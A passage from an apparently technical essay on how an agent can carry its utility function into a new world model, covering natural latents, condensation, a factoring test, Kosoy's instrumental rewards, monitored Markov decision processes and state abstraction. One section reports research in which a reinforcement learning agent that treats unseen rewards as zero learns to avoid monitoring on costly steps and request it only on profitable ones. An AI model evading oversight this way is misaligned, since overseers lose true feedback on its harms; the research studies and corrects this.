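In the first row, the message and the weather are independent, so a constant mediates between them. The model without a patient therefore qualifies, and V is not a function of anything in that model. With a second message, a model must also account for the two messages agreeing more often than they would by chance. But it can do this by using the first message as its latent variable, and the first message leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about V.

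With two batches of nine, the majority in each batch is wrong less than one time in a thousand. Any latent variable that accounts for the agreement between the batches must therefore determine V to within about 0.01 bits, so a guess of V based on it is wrong at most one time in 200. This holds even if the model's designer never thought of a patient. A utility function that depends on V would carry over to the new model almost unchanged.

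However, the messages must be independent records. Suppose a clerk writes down the outcome, correctly with probability 0.9, and all 18 messages are copies of the clerk's note. The two batches then always agree, and the exact natural latent is what the clerk wrote. Each batch still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the patient. A fact recorded only once is not a natural latent, however many times the record is copied. An agent that translated through the natural latent here would care about the note instead of the patient.

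### Latent variables with noise of their own

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a weaker form of redundancy. A latent variable R is a stochastic natural latent if it mediates between the observables X₁ and X₂ and if, once either observable is known, the other adds no information about R. Its redundancy errors are I(R; X₂ | X₁) and I(R; X₁ | X₂). The observables may leave R uncertain, but both must give the same distribution over R. A natural latent is called deterministic if each observable determines R.

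The weaker form does not give a unique translation. In the example of the 20-bit strings, appending an unrelated coin flip to the ten shared bits gives a stochastic natural latent, because the longer variable still mediates and neither string reveals anything about the flip. A utility function could depend on the flip, but another model need not contain anything corresponding to it. In the exact case, one can always discard such additions and recover a deterministic natural latent.

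Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a similar result holds in the approximate case, so that a stochastic natural latent with small errors guarantees a deterministic one whose errors are also small. This would be useful in practice because, according to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to find in a dataset. One only has to look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

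That essay, published in August 2025, also contains a proof. The proof first resamples the latent variable, replacing it with a random draw from its distribution given one of the observables. The new variable satisfies one redundancy condition exactly. The proof then improves this variable until no error can be reduced without increasing another, and merges the values that make identical predictions to get a deterministic variable.

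The resampling step relied on Wentworth and Lorell's lemma that resampling could increase the redundancy error by a factor of at most nine (*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, 2025). To prove it, they replaced the latent variable with a constant most of the time, which made all the errors arbitrarily small, and then used an approximation to the Kullback–Leibler divergence that works for nearly equal distributions. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the mistake in this proof in October 2025. The approximation requires the ratios between corresponding probabilities to be close to 1, but shrinking both probabilities by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. Harwood and Gillen had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and further work produced examples in which the factor was arbitrarily large. Both pairs of researchers had seen such cases in their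 numerical searches and taken them for rounding errors.

The argument from the stochastic version failed, but the translatability theorem still holds because it assumes deterministic redundancy and doesn't use resampling. Within weeks, Lorell repaired the resampling step in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) by measuring errors with the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each of the resampled variable's errors is then at most five times the sum of the original errors. The conjecture remained open for the Kullback–Leibler errors that the other theorems use.

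Numerical evidence suggested that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one with comparable error. Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, searched for pairs of observables where the best deterministic latent variable had a much larger total error than the best stochastic one. The largest ratio of deterministic to stochastic error they found was about 1.82 with two-valued observables and about 1.79 with three-valued observables. They also noted that some deterministic latent variables are always available. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X₁; X₂). A copy of X₁ has no mediation error, and its only redundancy error is H(X₁|X₂).

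In August 2026, Lorell proved that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent variable whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. The proof took about a month of work with large language models and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Others working with AI models soon lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96. They also extended the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. The constant cannot go below 1.948, because there is an example with that ratio.

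The theorem concerns the total error, and a stricter version that also kept the mediation error from rising would be false. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Consider a latent variable that reveals X₁ one time in ten and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.478 bits and its redundancy errors total 0.047 bits. A constant has a slightly larger mediation error, 0.531 bits, but no redundancy error, so its total is almost the same. Every other deterministic variable has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, so matching the original's mediation error with a deterministic variable requires at least about ten times its redundancy error.

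The constant of 96 is still too large for many uses. To guarantee a total deterministic error below 0.1 bits, the stochastic errors must total about 0.001 bits or less. The exact bias of Carol's coin is far above this limit, with a stochastic redundancy error of about half a bit for each batch. Longer batches do not help, because doubling the data always adds about half a bit of information about the bias. The theorem then guarantees only a deterministic latent variable with a total error below about 96 bits, while a constant latent variable already achieves 3.9 bits. The proof also does not construct the guaranteed variable, so an agent would still have to search for it.

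### Condensation

A natural latent captures what all the observables have in common. Many things that people value show up in only some of their data, and Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) allows for this. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook labelled with any question asked. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text fetched.

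In the mathematical version, the questions are given variables and the notebooks are latent variables. Every given variable must be recoverable from the latent variables that carry its label. *Elementary condensation* (2026) illustrates this rule with the words of a text, where knowing only that the topic is animals is not enough to tell whether a word is "cat" or "dog". The score for a set of questions is the sum of the entropies of the latent variables fetched. Each entropy is conditional on the latent variables that carry all of its variable's labels and at least one other, because the clerk always fetches those too. The score is never lower than the joint entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set of questions.

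The two 20-bit strings with ten bits in common show how this forces the information into a particular arrangement.

| Arrangement | Cost of X₁ alone (bits) | Cost of X₂ alone (bits) | Cost of both (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A separate notebook for each string | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Shared bits in one notebook, the rest of each string in its own | 20 | 20 | 30 |
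| Lower limit | 20 | 20 | 30 |

Only the third arrangement is perfect, and its shared notebook contains the natural latent.

Eisenstat's agreement theorem covers two perfect condensations of the same given variables. For any set of labels, the collection of latent variables carrying at least those labels in one condensation determines the corresponding collection in the other, and vice versa. The theorem matches whole collections, so an individual latent variable may have no exact counterpart if others carry all of its labels and more.

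The uniqueness of natural latents follows as a special case. We can label a natural latent with every observable, then give each observable a separate latent variable, labelled only with that observable, for whatever the natural latent leaves out. Redundancy and mediation ensure that this is a perfect condensation. Only the natural latent has every label, so the collection for the full set of labels contains nothing else. If two models each have a natural latent, the agreement theorem therefore implies that each natural latent determines the other.

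Condensation also covers cases with no natural latent. Suppose three hospital reports each give the outcomes of two patients without error. The first covers Ana and Ben, the second Ana and Cy, and the third Ben and Cy. If the patients' outcomes are independent, the three reports have no information in common, so only a constant is redundant across them. A constant does not mediate between the reports, because the first two both include Ana's outcome. A perfect condensation still exists, with one latent variable for each patient, labelled with the two reports that cover them. The agreement theorem matches these latent variables between models one at a time, so a utility function that counts recoveries would have a single translation.

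Perfect condensation also cannot recover a fact V that is recorded only once and imperfectly. It requires each latent variable to be a function of every given variable whose label it carries. If the only record of V is a message that may be wrong, V is not a function of that message, so the notebook can contain the message but not V.

Some data have no perfect or even nearly perfect condensation. Take two independent fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, so they have no common information to put in a shared notebook. Storing the variables in three separate notebooks takes 3 bits, but their joint entropy is 2 bits because any two of them determine the third. Demski attributes the problem to this pattern, in which variables provide more information together than separately.

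Approximate agreement is harder to guarantee, since information that belongs in one latent variable may end up in others. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes conditions under which it still holds. Every latent variable must be nearly recoverable from most of the given variables that it is labelled with, and the sets of labels must differ enough from one another. If two models meet these conditions, their latent variables match one to one. In one example, there are many biased dice, and each of many observations is the sum of a roll of two of them. If every die contributes to enough observations, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, two such models would both have the biases as their latent variables.

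Without enough separation between the sets of labels, the match is looser. Eisenstat considers a random walk, a path that moves one step up or down at random. One model describes the path by its position halfway along, then at a point in each half, and so on down to single steps. Another model does the same but divides the path at different points. The models share no single latent variable, but a few of the positions in one nearly determine each position in the other. A utility function that depends on the halfway position could therefore still be translated approximately, using several variables of the other model. Eisenstat considers it open whether this result can be improved and whether the analysis extends to other examples, such as the Ising model of a magnet near its critical temperature, where large domains contain smaller islands of the same shapes.

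## Testing whether a utility function survives the reduction

An agent can translate its goal through causal states or natural latents only if it can restate the goal in terms of them. The uniqueness theorems don't establish whether it can, because they concern the probabilities of observations, while a utility function can assign any number to any situation. For example, a utility function on the eight possible records of three coin flips consists of eight numbers, which an agent may choose freely. If the function depends only on the number of heads, it is determined by four numbers, one for each count. Someone who chose the eight numbers without regard to forecasts would almost certainly end up with a function that can't be restated in terms of the number of heads.

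### The factoring test

Let H be the history an agent has seen, including its own actions. Let S be the minimal state that it computes from H, and U the utility. If U depends on a latent variable, the history may leave its value uncertain, so the most the agent can work out is the expected utility given the history, E[U | H]. The utility function passes the test if this expectation depends on the history only through S:

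E[U | H] = E[U | S] for every history that can occur

An agent whose utility function passes can forget the history, keep only S, and still assign the same expected utilities. If the function fails, some pair of histories gives the same forecasts but different expected utilities, so no function of S can reproduce both.

The variance of U provides a measure of how much a reduction loses. The gap between the actual utility and its overall average is the sum of three smaller gaps:

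U − E[U] = (E[U | S] − E[U]) + (E[U | H] − E[U | S]) + (U − E[U | H])

Because S is a function of H, the second gap averages zero for any fixed value of S, and the third averages zero for any fixed history. The three gaps are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add:

Var(U) = Var(E[U | S]) + E[(E[U | H] − E[U | S])²] + E[Var(U | H)]

The first term is the variation in utility that can be predicted from the state. The second is the variation that can be predicted from the history but not from the state, and the third is the variation that can't be predicted even from the history. A utility function passes the test exactly when the second term is zero.

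For the patient in the distant country, U is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25. The minimal state for predicting the weather omits the message, so E[U | S] is always 0.5 and the first term is zero. The message moves the expected utility to 0.9 or 0.1, each 0.4 away from 0.5, so the second term is 0.4² = 0.16. The uncertainty about the patient that remains after the message contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

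| Case | Total variance | Kept by the state | Dropped by the state | Not revealed by any history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, with only weather to come | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Patient, with a second independent message to come | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Odd-length runs in the golden mean process | 0.247 | 0.099 | 0.148 | 0 |
| Two equally likely hidden states that nothing distinguishes | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

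In the second row, the first message is useful for forecasting. If it reports a recovery, the second message will do the same with probability 0.82, and otherwise with probability 0.18. The minimal state has to keep the first message, and the utility function passes. The observer's values are the same in both rows, so whether they survive depends on what remains to be predicted. (An agent could also try to pass by choosing a different prediction target, which raises questions of its own.)

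The last row also passes, although the utility function gives different values to two hidden states that the reduction merges. No history contained any information about which of the two was real, so merging them lost no information. Passing the test therefore shows only that the agent can evaluate its situation as accurately with S as with its whole memory, and S may still leave out things the agent values.

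### When a failed test changes a decision

A utility function can fail the test without changing any choice. The observer in the patient example has no influence over the recovery, so forgetting the message changes the expected utility of every option by the same amount and does not change their ranking. Failure can lead to worse choices when the agent's actions affect what the state omits.

Suppose the agent can donate to the patient's treatment. The patient recovers with probability 0.9 if the agent donates and 0.1 if it does not. Neither the donation nor the recovery affects anything the agent observes afterwards. The agent's memory of its action is the only evidence about the patient, but the minimal state omits it because it doesn't help predict later observations. Donating and not donating therefore lead to the same state, so an agent that ranks outcomes by that state is indifferent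 between them. If it does not donate, it loses 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in expected utility. If the state also includes a small cost of donating, the agent will never donate.

The variance split can badly understate this loss because it depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the agent donates half the time, the dropped term is 0.16, as before. If it donates with probability q, the term is 0.64 × q(1 − q), which is about 0.006 for an agent that donates one time in a hundred and zero for one that never does. A test on such an agent's own records would find almost no loss, even though the agent forgoes 0.8 nearly every time. A test of a utility function meant for decisions must therefore include the histories that the agent could bring about, however rarely it does so.

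### Rewards that no experiment can reveal

In the donation example, the agent knows how its action affects the patient. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers agents that have to learn this. Kosoy's Example 1 has two hypotheses that no experiment can separate. There is a starting state worth 1/2, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0, and all three produce the same observation. At every step, the agent chooses between two actions. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad one. Under the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

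If the hypotheses are equally likely, every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 per step. If a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ = 0.9, the agent's expected total is 5. Someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start would take the right action every time and earn 9.5. The difference of 4.5 is the agent's Bayesian regret, the standard measure in learning theory of what an agent loses through ignorance.

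Each hidden reward can be replaced with its expected value given the history, which Kosoy calls the perceived effective reward and which the factoring test also examines. This replacement leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged, so an agent that only maximises expected utility can use it, but it does not preserve regret. In Example 1, the perceived reward is 1/2 at every step, so the informed agent's total also falls to 5 and the calculated regret disappears, even though the agent is still no better at obtaining the good state.

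The utility function would fail the factoring test if the odds were unequal. If the first hypothesis has probability 0.7, the expected reward is 0.7 after the first action and 0.3 after the second, so the agent should always take the first. But the observations are the same either way, so the minimal state doesn't record which action the agent took. An agent that valued only that state would again be indifferent between the actions, and could lose up to 0.4 in expected reward per step. Whether a utility function passes the test can therefore depend on the prior probabilities.

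Kosoy attributes the trouble in Example 1 to rewarding states that are only labels in a model. Alice, the donor in Dominica, does not have this problem, because someone could measure whether the people she wants to help are well. Her case would resemble Example 1 if she cared instead about an undetectable being whose condition affected nothing else. Whether such a preference is meaningless is a separate, philosophical question. Kosoy's mathematical response is the instrumental reward function.

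### Instrumental states

An instrumental state specifies what would happen in response to anything the agent might do. Kosoy defines it recursively. There is only one state with no steps left, since there is nothing more to observe. A state with n + 1 steps left gives, for each action, the probability of each observation and, for each observation that can occur, the n-step state that follows. The full instrumental state continues this indefinitely. Any two different instrumental states can be told apart statistically, because under some policy they assign different probabilities to the agent's observations.

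An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each of these states, subject to two conditions. First, it must be affine, meaning that the reward for a mixture of states is the average of their rewards, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. Suppose an agent can open one of two boxes, and opening either box destroys the contents of the other. In one world, a coin flip decides whether both boxes contain a prize or both are empty. In another, it decides which one of them contains a prize. Whichever box the agent opens, it finds a prize half the time in both worlds, so the two worlds are the same instrumental state.

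A reward of 1 for having both boxes full has an expected value of 1/2 in the first world and 0 in the second, so it depends on something that no experiment could detect, and it is not affine. A reward equal to the number of prizes has an expected value of 1 in both worlds, so it is allowed. Kosoy derives the condition from expected utility theory. If an agent values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, and cannot distinguish the lottery from an instrumental state, it must value that state at the same average.

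The second condition, continuity, requires states that agree for long enough to have nearly the same reward. A reward for the fraction of time that a light is on over the infinite future breaks this condition, because two worlds could agree for any finite number of steps and then differ completely.

Every instrumental reward passes the factoring test, whatever the prior probabilities. Someone unsure which instrumental state they are in can average the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and this average consists of exactly the forecasts that the history supports. Because the reward is affine, its value at the average equals the expected reward, which therefore depends only on the forecasts.

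### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy's first theorem shows that the instrumental rewards are exactly those that some experiment can estimate without bias. An experiment here is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, together with a rule that gives the resulting record a bounded score. The expected score is always a continuous affine function of the instrumental state in which the experiment began. Conversely, every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1 is exactly the expected score of some experiment whose individual scores lie between −2 and 2.

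The number of prizes is a simple case. The agent opens one of two boxes at random and scores 2 if it finds a prize and 0 if it doesn't. If only one box has a prize, the agent picks it half the time and scores 1 on average.

Kosoy's proof extends this device to any number of steps. For a reward that depends on finitely many steps, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to how much the reward can vary depending on what the action reveals, and adjusts the score to compensate. The proof splits a reward that depends on the infinite future into a part that depends on the first few steps and a series of shrinking corrections that each depend on steps further ahead. The agent picks one of these parts at random, with larger parts more likely, runs the experiment for that part alone, and rescales the result.

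An unbiased estimate may be inaccurate in any single case. Before the message about the patient arrives, the recovery V is an instrumental reward, and the agent can estimate it by scoring 1.125 if the message reports a recovery and −0.125 if not. The average score is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 if the patient has recovered and 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0 if not, so the average equals V even though no single score does.

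The experiment may also ruin what it measures. Kosoy imagines a paperclip-making agent that controls machinery inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal, but sends the machinery into chaos and destroys the metal's shape. The theorem guarantees an estimate of the reward in the state at the start of the experiment, so the agent must keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from a few inspections.

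### Rewards that depend on memory

Once the message about the patient has arrived and only weather remains, no future experiment can estimate V, but the agent can still assign a reward of 0.9 or 0.1 based on the message it remembers. Kosoy calls a reward semi-instrumental if it depends on both the history and the instrumental state, and is continuous and affine in the instrumental state. The agent can estimate such a reward only while it remembers the history, and if it forgets, it may never be able to do so again. A reward can depend on the parity of a run of 1s or the memory of a donation in the same way, which is one reason an agent might store information that the minimal state drops.

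A disadvantage of the wider class is that every policy is optimal under some semi-instrumental reward, for example one given whenever the agent's last action was the one the policy prescribed. Showing that an agent maximises some semi-instrumental reward is therefore no evidence that it acts intelligently. Kosoy thinks instrumental rewards are arguably a better model of goal-directed behaviour because they depend only on the state of the environment.

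### The agent's own death

Instrumental rewards also have trouble with outcomes that occur after the agent is destroyed. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body. Her formalism assumes that observations continue forever, so one could represent death with a special observation that the agent receives at every step afterward and never before. But then death is a single instrumental state with a single reward, whether or not the person survived, so the robot cannot prefer a sacrifice that works to one that fails. A semi-instrumental reward could score the robot's last actions, but someone would have to supply each action's chance of success, because the robot would never see the result.

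Kosoy considers three other approaches. In the first, the agent continues after death as a "ghost" that observes the real world but cannot affect it. For instance, an AI connected to a room's camera might expect the video to continue after its shutdown. This allows different states after death, but Kosoy regards it as too fragile to rely on. The second approach allows unobservable rewards after death and gives up any guarantee that the agent can learn. The third, which she finds more promising, relies on an advisor who knows which irreversible actions are acceptable. Rewards would have to be instrumental while the agent was alive, but could take any values after its death. She expects such an agent to have a provable learning guarantee, but leaves the proof to future work.

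### Whether de Blanc's translation gives an instrumental reward

Someone who wants an instrumental reward will often start with a utility function defined in one model. De Blanc's procedure can extend it to another model, but Kosoy doubts that the result is generally instrumental. The earlier two-state example justifies this doubt, because de Blanc's best map can give the new states c and d utilities of 1 and 0 even though c and d are the same instrumental state.

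In that example, the original utility function was not instrumental either. If the original is instrumental, and each new state maps to a mixture of old states with exactly the same observable consequences, the translated utility is instrumental too. This is because, for an affine reward, the average that de Blanc's formula computes is the reward of the mixture, and the mixture is the same instrumental state as the new state. The match will usually be only approximate, however, and then the translated utility may not be instrumental. A new state whose predictions are an even mixture of those of two others should still have the average of their utilities, but de Blanc's search does not enforce this.

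Kosoy suggests extending the original reward directly to all instrumental states instead. There are usually many affine extensions, and the original utility function doesn't determine which to use. One option is to choose the extension that varies least, but several may tie. Another is to choose the one with the shortest description, measured by the length of a program that carries out the corresponding experiment.

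### Learning with rewards that are not always observed

An agent can also see the state but not know its reward. Kosoy imagines a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold but does not know whether gold is the heavier metal, so it has to weigh some. She proves that in problems of this kind, the average regret per step falls to zero as the agent becomes more patient, provided there are finitely many visible states, no irreversible mistakes and experiments of bounded average length. The regret falls roughly as the cube root of 1 − γ, ignoring a logarithmic factor. It falls faster, as the square root, for an agent that sees its rewards.

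*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) develops a framework for a similar situation. A Markov decision process is a standard model in which the agent sees the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The framework adds a monitor, a second process that determines whether the agent sees the reward. For example, if a household robot spills water while its owner is out, it receives no negative feedback, but the spill is just as undesirable. The agent's goal is to maximise the actual rewards, whether or not it sees them.

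Treating an unseen reward as zero gives an agent an incentive to avoid monitoring. In one example, moving between two places earns 2 in one direction and −10 in the other. An agent that asks for monitoring only on the profitable leg records a gain of 2 per round trip while losing 8. Parisi and colleagues found the same behaviour in a three-by-three grid, where the agent walked through penalty cells unmonitored and then asked for monitoring as it reached the goal. When the agent ignored unseen rewards instead of treating them as zero, it learned to seek monitoring all the time. The best method was to estimate the reward for each state and action from monitored steps, and use that estimate when the reward is hidden. Parisi and colleagues proved that this approach converges to an optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent can keep revisiting every state, the monitor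 never gives a false reward, and it eventually reveals every reward.

Even when every reward is observable, an agent may never observe some of them. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. To see the coins' rewards, the agent must press a button, which incurs a penalty. Many learning algorithms assume that unfamiliar options have high rewards until experience shows otherwise. An agent using such an algorithm keeps collecting the nearby coin without pressing the button, and because it never sees the reward, it never lowers its estimate. The paper's alternative periodically sends the agent to the combination of state and action it has tried least, whatever reward it expects there, and is guaranteed to find the optimal policy eventually.

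The donation example falls outside these guarantees because the agent never observes the reward of either action. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) define the set of problems that an agent cannot tell apart because they differ only in rewards it never observes. Their algorithm aims for the policy that is best in the worst case, where every such reward has its lowest possible value. If one path leads to gold, another to a snake and a third to something the agent can never see, the agent takes the gold, even if the third path leads to a greater treasure. They proved the first bound on how long learning takes in this setting: the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the worst-case optimum grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of observing a reward. A reward visible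 one time in twenty can therefore take about twenty times as long to learn about as one that is always visible.

This caution would not help the donor, because neither action's reward is ever visible. The agent would give both actions the lowest value and be indifferent again. It can prefer donating only if it gets the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 from elsewhere, such as a prior model of medicine or similar cases where someone did check on the patient.

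In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested how well a neural network can extend rewards from observed cases to unobserved ones. A simulated robot watered plants in a room but saw its rewards only in the left half. It learned to water plants in both halves, and its reward estimates were about as accurate on the right as on the left. The data did not strictly justify this, because the robot's observations were equally compatible with a reward function that penalised watering on the right. The problem therefore counts as unsolvable. The robot did well because the network treated similar plants alike and the designers had given similar plants similar rewards.

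The same tendency failed when they added cacti to the right half only. The robot never saw the penalty for watering a cactus, and it watered cacti about as often as plants. In another experiment, the robot could see the rewards for plants and cacti on the left, but the right half also contained five unfamiliar kinds of plant. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the observed rewards, each from different random starting settings, and chose policies that did well under the more pessimistic models. These policies watered one unfamiliar kind about a fifth as often as a policy based on a single model, while watering familiar plants slightly more. No policy ever watered either of two other unfamiliar kinds, although no reward the robot had seen was evidence against watering them.

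## Choosing what the state must predict

A state is minimal relative to a prediction target, which someone has to choose. A utility function that fails the factoring test for one target may pass it for another. In the patient example, the observer could forget the first message when only the weather remained to predict, but had to keep it when a second message was due.

A larger target never merges histories that a smaller one keeps separate. Any state that predicts next week's weather also predicts next week's rainfall, so one can compute the minimal state for rainfall from the minimal state for weather. If the target is a constant, all histories fall into one cell, and a utility function passes only if its expected value is the same for every history. If the target includes the whole history, every utility function passes, but the state keeps the whole history instead of summarising it.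 Each target between these extremes has its own minimal state, and the uniqueness theorems give no reason to prefer one target to another.

| Target | What the state keeps | What it merges | What both models must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own future observations | Whatever changes the agent's forecasts | Facts with no further effect on what the agent observes | The agent's observables |
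| Several observers' future observations | Whatever changes any of their forecasts | Facts that will reach none of them | All the observers' observables |
| Future rewards | Whatever changes the expected rewards | Visible differences that do not affect reward | The reward |
| Future human judgements | Whatever changes what people will report | Facts that people will report in the same way | The reports |
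| The agent's own past observations | The whole record | Nothing | The record |

In the patient example, requiring the state to predict other observers' observations as well can preserve the information the utility function needs. Suppose a nurse will check on the patient every day. A message reporting recovery makes it more likely that the nurse will find the patient well, so a state that predicts the nurse's observations has to keep the message. However, the distant observer never receives those observations and must treat them as a latent variable, and the model without a patient has no nurse either. Predicting other observers' observations therefore suits agents who pool their records, but it doesn't help an agent who has to translate alone.

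It also matters whether the state predicts the observers' observations jointly or one observer at a time. Suppose that after one history two nurses will watch the same coin flip, and after another each will watch a separate flip. Each nurse sees heads with probability 1/2 in both cases, so a state that predicts for one nurse at a time merges the two histories. If someone values agreement between the nurses, the state must predict their observations jointly to preserve that preference.

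### Targets built from rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers usually take the reward as given and ask how much detail an agent can ignore and still act well. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman arranged five possible answers in a hierarchy. Each is a state abstraction, a rule for grouping states into cells. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises what each rule preserves and how well two standard methods work on the resulting cells. In the table, an action's value is the total discounted reward expected after taking it, and Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates these values from experience.

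| What the states in a cell have in common | Does planning with the cells find an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning on the cells find one? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of reaching each cell, for every action (bisimulation) | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under an optimal policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, although the estimates may not settle |
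| The best action | Not always | Not always |

The last rule can fail because it discards how good each state is. Suppose two rooms each have a chest, one holding gold and the other a few coins, and the best action in either room is to open the chest. The rule puts both rooms in one cell, so an agent in the corridor outside has no reason to prefer the room with the gold.

Walsh and colleagues compare three of the rules in a grid world whose states record the agent's X and Y position, a colour and a counter. The agent can advance the counter for a penalty of 1, or change the colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour, but neither action is worth taking. Grouping states by optimal action values keeps X, Y and the colour, because the colour affects the penalty for changing it. Grouping by the best action and its value keeps only X and Y. Grouping by the best action alone keeps only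 X, and planning with X alone gives a suboptimal policy.

All three rules drop the counter. Bisimulation would drop it too, because advancing the counter always carries the same penalty and changes nothing else that affects reward. An agent that could see the counter and had to predict all its observations would need to keep it. Predicting rewards and predicting observations are different targets, and neither always preserves more than the other. In the golden mean process, for example, a state that only has to predict observations drops the parity of a run of 1s, even if the agent's reward depends on it.

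In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) extend part of the ladder to agents that see only a history of observations. They call a state self-predictive if it predicts both the expected reward and its own next value. A state that can update itself and predicts both observations and rewards is self-predictive, and a self-predictive state determines the optimal action values, but neither implication holds in reverse.

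Without the reward condition, self-prediction would be trivial, because a state that never changes predicts itself perfectly. Some target outside the state has to stop it from collapsing. Ni and colleagues prove that the optimal action values can serve this purpose too. If a state z predicts its own next value z′ and determines the optimal values Q, one can recover the expected reward for an action a:

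R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ · E[max Q(z′, a′)]

Here γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the next action a′. Replacing rewards with values in the target therefore loses no information about the reward if the state also predicts itself.

A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no question of whether two states belong together with a distance. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) gives a version for a fixed policy:

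d(x, y) = c_R · |r_x − r_y| + c_T · W(P_x, P_y)

The first term compares the rewards in states x and y. In the second, W is the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, that probability must be moved to turn x's distribution over next states into y's. The constants c_R and c_T weight the two terms. If x and y have equal rewards but lead with certainty to states at distance 1 from each other, and c_T is 0.9, then x and y are at distance 0.9.

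If the agent never receives any reward under its policy, a distance of zero between all states satisfies this equation. All states then merge, including those from which the agent could earn a lot of reward under a different policy. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists sparse rewards as a challenge for these methods.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare whole models instead of states. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should model only what matters for its planning. A standard planning step takes a function v that assigns a value to each state, and updates it under a policy π:

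(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ · v(S′)]

The new value of state s is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state S′. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they give the same new values for every policy and function in the set.

Suppose a value function assigns 0, 1 and 2 to three states. In one model, an action always leads to the middle state. In another, it leads to the worst or the best state with equal probability. The average next value is 1 in both, so if the models also predict the same rewards, they are value equivalent for this function even though they never predict the same next state. A second function that assigns 1 to the middle state and 0 to the others distinguishes them, because its average is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

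Adding policies or functions to the sets can only rule out more models. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets contain all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the environment remains. When there are finitely many states and actions and the rewards are known, it is enough to have as many linearly independent functions as states, and enough policies to cover every action in every state.

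Smaller sets allow simpler models. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that these models can ignore aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. Grimm and colleagues also show that when the agent can only choose from a limited class of models, the one that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent to the environment, even if another model in the class is.

This flexibility is useful for planning, but it doesn't solve the translation problem, because value equivalence doesn't determine which of the many models it allows to use. It also treats the reward as part of the model and assumes that all the models use the same states, so that the same function v can be applied to each. In an ontological crisis, however, the agent's new model has different states and no reward function yet.

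### Putting utility into the target

Requiring the state to predict utility is a direct way to preserve a utility function. In the golden mean process, adding the reward for odd-length runs to the target splits state A back into Odd and Even, and the utility function passes the test. The method works between models here because anyone with the record of symbols can calculate the parity. But this also means the utility function was already defined on shared data and needed no translation.

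In the patient example, if the target includes the recovery V, the old model's minimal state keeps the message, and the observer's utility function passes. To construct the same state in the new model, however, the observer must know the probability that model gives to V after each history, and the new model has no patient and therefore no V. If the new model had a variable that the observer knew to correspond to V, the observer could restate the utility function directly in terms of that variable. Putting utility into the target therefore requires the correspondence that the translation was supposed to provide.

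The observer might try to avoid this by keeping the old model only to calculate expected utilities, but this would also preserve the old model's mistakes. The old model would assign an expected utility of 0.9 to histories with a favourable message and 0.1 to the rest, and these values would apply in any model with the same observables. Suppose the observer learns that a broken machine prints the messages at random. If the old model cannot represent such a machine, it will still assign 0.9 to a favourable message, and the observer will still value messages that carry no information about the patient.

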